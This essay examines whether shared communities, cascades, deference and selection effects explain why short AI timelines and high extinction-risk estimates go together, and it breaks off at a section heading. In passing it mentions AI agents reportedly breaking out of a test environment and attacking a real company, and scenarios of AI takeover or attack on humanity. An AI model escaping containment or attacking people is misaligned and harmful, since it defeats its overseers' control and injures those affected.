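# Do shared communities explain why short AI timelines and high AI risk estimates go together?

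## AI timelines, risk estimates and the communities that discuss them

People who work on artificial intelligence disagree about when it will match or exceed human abilities, and about whether it will then do catastrophic harm. An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A risk estimate, often written as P(doom), is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparably severe catastrophe. These beliefs are separate, since someone can expect machines to outdo every human expert by 2028 and look forward to it. Yet people with the shortest timelines often give the highest risk estimates, and many of them know one another, read the same few websites and have worked for the same few organisations. They may have looked harder at the evidence than everyone else, and they may also have picked up both beliefs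 from one another.

### What the numbers refer to

A complete timeline gives the probability that AI will reach some level by each future year, and may leave some probability for never. In conversation, people reduce it to the year by which they see a 50% chance, and a "short" timeline is one whose 50% year is soon. That year depends heavily on what AI has to be able to do. The research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the results, gives a 50% year of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task and 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable. These two answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Researchers who answered the next round, in December 2024, gave 2042 and 2098, according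 to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the gap is so wide.

Forecasters with short timelines tend to name narrower milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, uses two. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In November 2026, all the group's forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, but they gave a Top-Expert-Dominating AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

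Near dates are also common outside that group when the milestone is modest enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 AI will complete eight-hour software tasks four times out of five. The median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) gives the same chance by 2028. Some people use "timelines" to mean the time until an event rather than a capability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists such events, including a point of no return after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, and everybody's death.

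Risk estimates can be even more ambiguous. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish catastrophic risks, which affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential risks, after which humanity can never recover its potential. Existential risks include extinction, but also survival under a permanent machine dictatorship, so a person's P(doom) can be well above their P(extinction). In April 2023, Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, gave a 46% probability to humanity irreversibly wrecking its future within ten years of building powerful AI, 22% to an AI takeover, and 20% to most humans dying within those ten years. Grey and Segerie list his P(doom) as 46%.

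Risk estimates also depend on the end date. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports on a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters of different sizes. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had recently put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Wording cannot explain that difference, because killing everyone includes killing a billion, so Hubinger's estimate for the milder disaster must be at least as high.

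Other laboratory researchers' estimates are not comparable with his. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives an estimate of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Researchers also disagree when asked the same carefully worded question. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, while others called the risk low and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.

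A dated risk estimate also depends on the timeline by plain arithmetic. If the catastrophe requires powerful AI, then

P(doom by 2036) = P(powerful AI by 2036) × P(doom by 2036, given powerful AI by 2036).

Suppose two people both think powerful AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived. One gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 and reports a 10% risk of catastrophe by then. The other gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and reports a 2% risk. The person with the shorter timeline reports the higher risk, even though the two agree about how dangerous the technology is. Estimates without an end date mostly avoid this problem.

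### Four combinations of belief

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, combines short timelines with a high risk estimate. In August 2026 he put the chance of the automated researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%, and by November he thought 2027 likely. He and his co-authors say that companies are not on track to align such a system. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has long timelines and a low risk estimate. He has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and Grey and Segerie list his P(doom) as below 0.01%. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says he worries instead about a few companies controlling everyone's information.

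Some people combine short timelines with low risk estimates. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told a Stanford audience in March 2024 that AI could pass any test people take within five years, and he has since complained publicly about "doomer" narratives. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI, so he has a commercial reason to be optimistic. A poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* summarises, suggests that some researchers hold similar views. Of the respondents, 46.6% said that artificial general intelligence already existed or could arrive within two years, and 29.1% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be negative. Even if all the pessimists had short timelines, 17.5% of the sample would have short timelines without expecting a bad outcome. They may not have a low P(doom), though,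 since a person can expect a good result on balance and still see a 10% chance of disaster.

Christiano's 2023 estimates are an example of long timelines combined with high risk. In an interview that October, he gave a 15% chance that AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun, would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. His 50% year was therefore after 2040, while his P(doom) was 46%. His views have since changed, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

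Many of his colleagues' views shifted with his in the autumn of 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes people who once thought their worst fears were perhaps a decade away and now think they could come true in the next few years. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that staff inside the laboratories "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Coxon left because he was alarmed and was speaking for colleagues who had stayed, so his account doesn't show how many of them hold this belief.

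### Rationalists, effective altruists and laboratories

The rationalist community grew out of blogs about how to reason well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias* from 2006 and started the group site LessWrong in 2009. He had already co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, so the community was concerned about AI from the start. MIRI's early donors included the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, a Boston programmer first used the term P(doom) in 2009 and Yudkowsky spread it. Rationalists also gather on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

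Effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, began in Oxford. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. The Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours followed in 2011. The movement's first priority was global poverty, but some members later put AI risk first, arguing that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing. EA's largest funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It has funded MIRI, and in 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, then joined OpenAI's board.

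Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and in 2021 a group of its staff led by Dario and Daniela Amodei left to found Anthropic. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round, and Moskovitz also invested in that round. Meta and the Chinese developers have no comparable history with either movement.

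The personal ties are as close as the financial ones. According to Mother Jones, Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board and is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, and one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from the company during that time and declined it. METR takes no money from the laboratories but acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people who work there. Beliefs could spread between groups through such ties, but the ties alone don't show that any have.

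### Five explanations

Deference means adopting someone's view, or moving toward it, because that person holds it. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the arguments alone. Someone whose independent impression is a 5% risk might settle on 20% after learning that colleagues she respects say 30%. She may be right to defer, as a patient usually is with a doctor. But anyone who then treats her 20% as independent of her colleagues' estimates is counting their views twice.

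A selection effect is a pattern produced by who joins a group or answers a survey, rather than by anything the group does to its members. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard discussion on AI and extinction began, the audience's median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to differences in wording, answer format and date. Published interviews with laboratory staff are also subject to selection effects. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

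There are at least five possible reasons why short timelines and high risk estimates turn up together in these circles:

1. One belief is a reason for the other. A researcher who comes to expect automated AI research in 2027 decides that nobody will have learned to control it by then, and raises her risk estimate.
2. Both follow from the same public evidence. A reader sees AI agents break out of a test environment and attack a real company, and concludes both that AI is more capable than he thought and that it is harder to control.
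3. Deference and shared reading pass on both. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's team, appeared on the EA Forum and, through Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, in front of Alexander's readers, and anyone who trusts its authors gets an intelligence explosion around 2027 and a possible AI attack on humanity by 2030 in one sitting.
4. Members conform. A newcomer who privately thinks 2045 and 2% says "early 2030s, maybe 15%" at a dinner in Berkeley, because he does not want to look naive.
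5. People who already hold both beliefs join. A student who is already frightened of imminent AI applies for a safety fellowship, and her unworried classmate takes a job in finance.

More than one of these explanations can hold at once, but they predict different things, so evidence can help to tell them apart. If short timelines are a reason for worry, the two beliefs should go together even among people who have never heard of LessWrong. If public evidence explains both, informed outsiders should move toward the members' estimates as it accumulates, and the members' past forecasts should have been fairly accurate. If people defer to others, their independent impressions should vary more than the estimates they announce, and in the extreme case, an information cascade, later agreement would add no evidence. If people conform, their anonymous answers should differ from their public ones.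 If recruitment is the main cause, newcomers should already hold both beliefs when they arrive. Shared reading and conformity could each produce a correlation across the whole population without either belief affecting the other, because membership would then be a confounder, a common cause of both answers. Recruitment cannot produce such a correlation, since it changes nobody's mind. But it does bring people who already hold both beliefs into the community, and a survey that draws heavily on its members can then show a stronger link than exists in the whole population.

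The METR report of November 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate the influence of evidence from the influence of trust. METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping, and Lifland and colleagues name the report as the main reason for their new dates. The report is public, but Mother Jones points out that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders who accept the estimate are partly trusting METR. Days later, OpenAI published richer data and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. Ramez Naam, a sceptic of imminent superintelligence, uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Readers who shortened their timelines that week may have weighed these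 sources according to whom they already trusted.

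## How beliefs spread without new evidence, in models and in the laboratory

Someone who trusts METR over OpenAI, or the reverse, is relying on other people's conclusions without seeing all their evidence. This is common and usually works well. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied how it can go wrong even when everyone acts rationally. Their best-known example is the information cascade, in which people follow those who chose before them and ignore their own information.

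### Ann, Bob and Carol

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide, one after another, whether to adopt some behaviour. Suppose the behaviour is leaving one's job to work on AI safety, and that this is the right choice only if powerful AI will arrive soon. Before anyone acts, "soon" and "late" are equally likely. Each person has one private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the true answer with probability p, which is greater than one half. The signals are independent once the truth is fixed. Everyone can see earlier people's choices but not their signals.

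Suppose p = 0.6. Ann goes first and has only her own signal, so she follows it. If she leaves her job, everyone can infer that her signal was "soon". If Bob, who goes next, also gets a "soon" signal, he leaves too. If his signal is "late", it exactly cancels Ann's, so he is back at 50% and tosses a coin to decide.

Carol sees that both of them left. Ann's choice makes the odds of "soon" 3 to 2. Bob's choice is weaker evidence, because he might have tossed a coin. He would leave 80% of the time if the answer is "soon" and 70% of the time if it is "late". Together, the two choices give Carol odds of 12 to 7, or 63%, for "soon". If her own signal is "late", the odds fall to 8 to 7, or 53%, so she still leaves her job, against her own evidence. Because she would have left whatever her signal was, the next person learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same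 position as Carol.

How often does the queue settle on the wrong answer? Suppose the truth is "soon". After two people, both have left with probability 0.48, both have stayed with probability 0.28, and they have split with probability 0.24. After a split, Carol can tell that the two signals cancelled and she starts afresh, as Ann did. The process repeats until a pair agrees, so the long-run chance of a wrong cascade is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%. For any p it is

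P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)],

which is the limit of the expression in the 1992 paper as the queue grows. It is still 19% at p = 0.75. Fewer than one queue in a thousand is still undecided after ten people.

With p = 0.6, Ann alone is right 60% of the time. The thousandth person in the queue, who has watched 999 others, is right 63% of the time. If 101 people had written their signals on a blackboard instead, the majority signal would have been right about 98% of the time.

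Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached similar conclusions and gives a starker example. 100 diners are choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, and all of them start out thinking that A is slightly more likely to be the better one, by 51% to 49%. Of these diners, 99 have signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner's signal cancels out the first, so she relies on the 51% and also chooses A, and the other 98 follow for the same reason. If they had shared their signals, they would have been practically certain that B was better.

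The second diner's choice is best for her but leaves everyone behind her worse off. If she had followed her own signal anyway, the third diner and everyone after would have chosen B. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing one another's choices.

A stubborn person can therefore help the others. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of the field, describes what happens if Bob is slightly overconfident and always follows his own signal instead of tossing a coin. Ann's and Bob's choices then reveal both their signals, and at p = 0.6 the long-run accuracy of the queue rises slightly, from 63% to about 66%.

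A slightly better-informed leader can make the group less accurate. If Ann's signal is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, Bob should defer to her whatever his own signal is, and so should everybody after him. The whole queue then relies on one signal and is right 61% of the time, compared with 63% without a leader. Bikhchandani and his co-authors note a precaution against this in the Talmud, which reports that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. A newcomer to AI forecasting who begins with the most famous names encounters opinions in the opposite order.

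### When a herd turns around

People in a cascade know that it rests on little evidence, so a little new evidence can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove in the 1992 paper that a public signal weaker than any one person's private signal can be enough, even if millions have already joined. In our queue, Carol and everyone behind her know that Bob may have tossed a coin. If someone publishes one more piece of evidence for "late", the next person goes back to consulting her own signal.

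Occasional public evidence also makes a correct cascade more likely. With p = 0.75, a queue of 1,000 people ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time if nothing is published. An average of one public signal per queue raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. The 1992 paper also cites a village in New Mexico where 84 growers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. None planted it in 1945 and 60% did in 1947, but only 3% did in 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

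A cascade can break merely because people suspect that the right answer has changed. Suppose that after 100 people have chosen, there is a 10% chance that the right answer is redrawn at random, and so a 5% chance that it is now different. The next person then has good reason to follow her own signal again, and a new cascade forms. The chance that the crowd reverses its choice is more than 9%, nearly twice the chance that the right answer changed.

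Unlike a cascade, conformity that comes from social pressure becomes harder to reverse as the group grows, because dissent gets harder as more people agree. In principle, an observer can tell the two apart by how a group responds to news. A sudden reversal on weak news suggests a cascade, while resistance to strong news suggests pressure (or good private reasons). This test is difficult to apply to the people who shortened their timelines in November 2026, because METR's report on Anthropic was substantial news and a well-informed group would have changed its views too.

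Very strong private evidence can also prevent a lasting wrong herd. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how far one could move someone with no other evidence, and unbounded if there is always some chance of one strong enough to overturn any given level of confidence. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that people eventually learn the truth if and only if signals are unbounded. Sooner or later someone with overwhelming evidence acts against the herd, and everyone else realises how strong that evidence must have been. An AI lab employee who has worked with an unreleased model might have such evidence, but confidentiality may stop her from sharing it.

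This may not be very reassuring, because if gathering private evidence takes even a little effort, people eventually stop doing it, however strong that evidence might have been. Forming one's own view of AI timelines can take weeks of reading, while reading a well-known forecaster's summary takes ten minutes. Smith and Sørensen also found that when people have different preferences, learning can stall without any herd. Each type of person keeps splitting between the two options, but the history of choices is no longer informative for anyone. Careers at frontier laboratories may be an example. Some people join because they think AI is safe, and others because they think it is dangerous and want to make it safer, so an onlooker can't infer much about risk from the number who join.

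### People who publish probabilities

Ann, Bob and Carol could only leave or stay, but forecasters publish numbers, which helps protect against cascades. If Carol had to publish a probability, she would write 72% after a "soon" signal and 53% after a "late" one, so the next person could tell which signal she had received. In a 1993 paper, the economist In Ho Lee showed that wrong cascades can always occur when people choose among separate options, and that a continuous range of choices generally removes them. Banerjee's main model is an exception. In it, people choose from a continuous range but earn a reward only for choosing the exact answer, so they have reason to copy someone who may have found it. A pundit whom people will remember only for naming the right year is in a similar position.

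People round their estimates, however, and in the 2021 review Bikhchandani and colleagues work out how rounding affects herding. Each person chooses from a menu of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and receives a penalty equal to the squared distance from the truth. If each person's signal is correct with probability p = 0.7 and the menu is only 0, 0.5 and 1, the first person picks 0.5 whatever her signal, because either extreme is too risky. Her choice reveals nothing about her signal, so everyone after her picks 0.5 as well. Adding two more options cuts the typical error of the eventual herd from 0.5 to below 0.2. The menu has to be finer when each person's evidence is weaker. If p is only 0.51, people still herd on the middle option when the menu has 49 numbers, about two percentage points apart.

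Risk estimates are nearly always round numbers, and the evidence behind each one is often thin. Suppose the accepted figure in some circle is 20%, and eight people each have an independent reason that would move them to 22%. Pooling their reasons would bring them to about 40%. But if each reports to the nearest five points, all eight say 20%, and a ninth person who takes their agreement as confirmation misses that their combined evidence supports a higher estimate. Words and actions can convey even less than rounded numbers. "Short timelines" might mean anything from 2027 to the mid-2030s, and quitting a job in protest is a yes-or-no signal.

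The other problem with published probabilities is that forecasters have often already adjusted them in response to other people's views. Forecasts appear in blog posts, podcasts and surveys, in no clear order, and few forecasters say what they thought before they talked to their friends. If readers knew the exact order, and knew that each forecaster had properly accounted for the one before, they could ignore every forecast except the latest, which would reflect everyone's evidence.

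There is good reason to think that the communities around AI are less prone to cascades than this suggests, because rationalists and effective altruists publish long arguments as well as conclusions. That is like showing everyone in the queue your signal, and people do converge on the truth when signals are visible. How far this helps depends on whether readers check the arguments or skip to the number at the end, and whether they notice that ten posts are making the same argument.

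### Counting the same evidence twice

In the cascade, Carol knows that Bob's choice depended partly on Ann's and discounts it, but real people often don't make this adjustment. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear, which it calls persuasion bias. In such a group, a person's influence depends on how well connected she is as well as how accurate she is, because a well-connected person's opinion reaches the others by several routes.

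Eyster and Rabin (2010) model the same kind of mistake among people who act in sequence. Each person assumes that everyone earlier reported only a private signal. Suppose everyone starts at 50% on whether AI will automate its own research by 2030, and they publish exact probabilities one after another. Ann has evidence that favours yes by 3 to 1. Bob, Carol and Dan each have independent evidence that favours no by 2 to 1.

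| | Private evidence | Publishes, if everyone is careful | Publishes, if everyone double-counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 to 1 for yes | 75% | 75% |
| Bob | 2 to 1 for no | 60% | 60% |
| Carol | 2 to 1 for no | 43% | 69% |
| Dan | 2 to 1 for no | 27% | 84% |

Bob's estimate is correct in both columns, because Ann had nobody to copy. The mistake begins with Carol, the third person. If she is careful, she knows that Bob's 60% already contains Ann's evidence, so she adds only her own and arrives at 43%. If she is careless, she treats Ann's 75% and Bob's 60% as separate findings in favour of yes. This counts Ann's evidence twice and brings her to 69%, even though two of the three people had evidence against. Dan, making the same mistake, counts Ann's evidence four times. A fifth person with the same contrary evidence as Dan would count Ann's evidence eight times and publish 96%, when the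 group's evidence supports 16%.

Double-counting evidence can mislead people even when everyone's actions reveal exactly what they believe. Eyster and Rabin simulated such a setting, in which some signals were also very strong. Rational people always learn the truth there, but people who double-counted became completely confident of the wrong answer in 11% of runs. Eyster and Rabin also describe three people who take turns forever and get a new signal each time. Each could work out the truth alone, but on average each does worse when able to see the other two.

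A rational herd can be wrong often only if its members aren't very confident. In our cascade, Carol and everyone behind her should think they have a 63% chance of being on the right side before they look at their own signals, and they are right 63% of the time. A rational herd that is 99% confident is right 99% of the time. Double-counting can therefore make a community both very confident and frequently wrong, which a cascade among careful reasoners cannot do. Somebody who defends a high P(doom) partly because many thoughtful people hold it should ask how many of them reached it separately.

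### Why one cascade does not link two beliefs

Neither mechanism, as described so far, explains why short timelines and high risk estimates go together. Suppose a cascade leads everyone in some circle to say that AI will arrive soon. This doesn't change their views about danger, so some are frightened and some are delighted. Within the circle, short timelines don't correlate with any other view, because everyone has them. If a separate cascade on risk starts with a different leader, its outcome doesn't depend on the first.

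Social influence can link short timelines to high risk estimates only if people get both beliefs from the same sources. They might get both at once, from a scenario like *AI 2027* or from a friend who explains that AI is close and will probably go badly. Or they might get them at different times, taking a timeline from a blogger in spring and a risk estimate from the same blogger in autumn. Either way, a person's answer to one question is evidence of whom they listen to, and therefore of their answer to the other.

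DeMarzo and colleagues reach a stronger result. In their model, persuasion bias makes people's opinions on many issues converge to a single left-right spectrum, even if the issues have no logical connection. People listen to the same acquaintances about every issue, so after enough conversation a person's position on any issue reflects her place in the network, and you can guess her other views from one of them.

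But copying alone doesn't determine which beliefs go together. If two leaders disagree about both timelines and risk, and each gains a thousand followers who copy them, the two beliefs will line up almost perfectly across the 2,000 people. Yet if the leaders formed their two opinions independently, short timelines are as likely to go with low risk as with high risk. Explaining why short timelines go with high risk therefore requires explaining why the early leaders held that pair of beliefs. Perhaps it was an accident of who started the conversation, or perhaps the leaders had a reason for thinking that one belief supports the other. In the second case, the followers have inherited an argument along with the beliefs, and it might be a good one.

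### Experiments on copying

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested whether people form cascades, in which they follow earlier guesses over their own evidence. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and six participants each drew a ball in private, which matched the urn's majority colour two-thirds of the time. They then guessed the urn one after another, in public, and earned two dollars for a correct guess. In the sessions with this design, a cascade was possible in 56 rounds and formed in 41. In the other 15, somebody trusted their own ball when the odds favoured following the others. Only six people guessed in each round, so the experiment can't show whether a cascade would have lasted.

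Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and then varied the rules. In one version they rewarded participants for conforming to what others reported, to imitate settings where people have an incentive to agree. They too observed substantial cascades. That version is closer to life in a professional community, where a person may be penalized more for being wrong alone than for being wrong with everybody else.

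Expertise doesn't reliably stop people from copying others' mistakes. The 2021 review cites a field experiment in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals. It also cites an experiment in which people chose songs to download after seeing what others had downloaded. The researchers ran several separate copies of the experiment, and the popularity rankings in one copy were only weakly correlated with those in another. Two communities that start with the same evidence about AI might likewise end up with quite different beliefs.

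In these experiments people made choices, but forecasters mostly exchange estimates. The best-known experiment on exchanging estimates seems to show that they shouldn't. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy or the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw everyone's estimates, some saw only the group's average, and some saw neither. The estimates of those who saw other people's answers moved closer together, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. The truth tended to end up near the edge of the range of answers or outside it, yet the students became more confident.

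Conferring did not necessarily make the students less accurate. For any group, the average squared error of the members equals the squared error of the group's mean plus the variance of their answers, so if the variance shrinks and the mean stays the same, the average squared error falls. Suppose three people expect powerful AI in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and it arrives in 2045. If they confer and all settle on 2040, their average squared error falls from about 92 to 25. An onlooker, however, used to see a twenty-year range that contained the true date, and now sees three people agreeing on the wrong year. Each of them may be right to listen to the others, but a reader who treats their agreement as three separate confirmations is making a mistake.

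Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence can also make a group more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online to make numerical estimates, such as the calories in a plate of food. Each person answered alone, then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In some networks of 40 people everyone had four contacts, while in others everyone else was connected only to one central person. Where everyone had equal influence, the group's mean became more accurate, because the people who were initially closest to the truth revised the least and so pulled the others towards them. In the centralised networks, the group moved towards the central person's estimate, which improved the mean if that estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth and worsened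 it if not.

The two experiments differ less than they seem to, since Lorenz and colleagues also had groups in which nobody was at the centre. They had only twelve groups of twelve, so they may have missed a modest improvement. Becker and colleagues' result on centralised networks seems more important for AI, where a handful of writers and one or two websites reach almost everybody who follows the subject closely.

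### Belief and pressure

People in all of these studies may have changed their answers because they thought others knew something, or because they didn't want to stand out. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named these motives informational and normative influence. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about the world, which changes what a person believes. Normative influence means going along with others to be accepted, so a person may change her answer without changing her mind.

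Deutsch and Gerard adapted an experiment by Solomon Asch in which a participant hears several actors give the same wrong answer about which of three lines is as long as a fourth, and then has to answer. Participants who answered anonymously from separate booths went along with the wrong answer less often than those who answered face to face, but they still did so sometimes. Concern about looking odd explained some of the errors, and the rest seem to have come from people doubting their own judgment. Participants copied the wrong answers more when the experimenters offered a prize to the groups that made the fewest mistakes, although copying could only hurt their group's chances. They copied much less when they wrote down their own answer before hearing anyone else's.

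Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite the same work as finding that people are more susceptible to informational influence when they are less certain of their own judgement. Most people can compare two lines, but hardly anyone can be sure of their own estimate of the chance of human extinction, so we should expect influence to be strongest on such estimates, even among people who don't care about fitting in. An anonymous survey of AI researchers would therefore remove only part of the effect. It would show what they privately believe, but they might believe it because their colleagues do.

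### Questions without quick feedback

In the laboratory, experimenters always know the right answer. Nobody will know the right answer to a question about extinction in time to use it, and even questions about timelines will take years to settle. Of the laboratory findings, the benefit that Becker and colleagues found is probably the most weakened by this difference. It depended on accurate people sticking to their estimates, and people can tell roughly how good they are at guessing calories because they have read a lot of food labels. Nobody has a record of predicting the consequences of superhuman AI, so the people who don't change their estimates might be the best informed, but they might also be the most stubborn or have built a career on their estimate.

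The models also apply less neatly to beliefs about AI. Each person in the queue has evidence that nobody else has, and the loss comes from ignoring it. Much of the evidence about AI is public, and thousands of people have read the same benchmark results. If they then agree, it may be because they all read the results correctly, not because of a cascade. Each person's separate contribution is mostly a judgement about what the results mean, so someone who abandons her own judgement for a famous person's is closer to Carol than someone who merely reads the same charts as everyone else.

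Beliefs about timelines can also be tested against public evidence more often than beliefs about risk. New models come out every few weeks, and anyone can check whether they do what forecasters expected. By the 1992 paper's calculations, even occasional public signals should be enough to break up a wrong herd about timelines fairly soon. Evidence about risk is harder to interpret. An incident in which AI agents attack a company shows that control can fail, but it is consistent with both a 5% and a 50% chance of catastrophe. A mistaken consensus about risk could therefore last much longer than one about timelines, and this applies equally to people who dismiss the danger and people who fear it.

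## What shared membership does to a correlation and to a count of opinions

If a community has settled on its own answers, a survey that mixes its members with outsiders can show a correlation between short timelines and high risk estimates even if there is none within either group. In a count of opinions, a hundred members who share the same sources may deserve no more weight than three or four people who formed their views independently.

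### A correlation made of two averages

Suppose a researcher surveys 200 people, half of whom belong to the rationalist community. Each person gives the year by which they think powerful AI is 50% likely, and rates their worry about a catastrophe from 0 to 10. Outsiders give an average date of 2050 and an average worry of 4, while members give 2035 and 7. In both groups the standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the group's average) is 10 years for the date and 2 points for worry. Inside each group the two answers are unrelated, so members who say 2030 are no more worried, on average, than members who say 2045.

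The groups therefore differ by 1.5 within-group standard deviations on both questions. To get the correlation across all 200 people, express every answer in within-group standard deviations and count earlier dates as higher. The overall average lies halfway between the groups. Each answer is then the sum of a group part, which is +0.75 for members and −0.75 for outsiders, and a personal part with a variance of 1:

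variance of each answer = 1 + 0.75² = 1.5625

covariance of the two answers = 0 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

correlation = 0.5625 / 1.5625 = 0.36

The personal parts are unrelated, so they add nothing to the covariance. The group parts add 0.5625 for everyone, because members are above average on both questions and outsiders are below average on both, so the product is always positive. For two groups of equal size whose averages differ by d standard deviations on both questions, the correlation is (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4), which is 0.2 for a gap of one standard deviation and 0.5 for a gap of two.

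A within-group correlation is a correlation among members of one group, and a between-group correlation arises because groups have different averages. In this survey the within-group correlation is zero, so the whole 0.36 comes from differences between the groups. A respondent who said 2030 is probably more worried than most, because she is probably a member. Once you know she is a member, you learn nothing more about her worry from her date.

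The two answers may well be correlated within real groups. If that correlation is w in both groups, the overall correlation is (w + d²/4) / (1 + d²/4). With the same gap of 1.5, a within-group correlation of 0.3 gives 0.55 overall, and one of −0.2 still gives 0.23. So people with short timelines can worry more than others across a whole survey, even if they worry slightly less than others within each group. Membership adds to the covariance only if the groups differ on both questions. For example, it would add nothing if members had shorter timelines than outsiders but worried just as much.

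The correlation depends on the share of members the researcher recruits as well as on the gap. If members make up a share q of the respondents, q(1 − q)d² replaces d²/4. With a gap of 1.5, the correlation is 0.36 when members are half the sample, 0.17 when they are 10%, and 0.02 when they are 1%, even though the beliefs within each group are the same.

Looking only inside groups can mislead in the other direction, by understating a real link. Suppose that expecting AI soon makes people worry, and that the correlation across the whole population is 0.5. In a community where timelines vary only half as much as in the whole population, the same effect produces a correlation of 0.28. If everyone in the community gave exactly the same date, no correlation could be measured.

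### Three places for membership in the diagram

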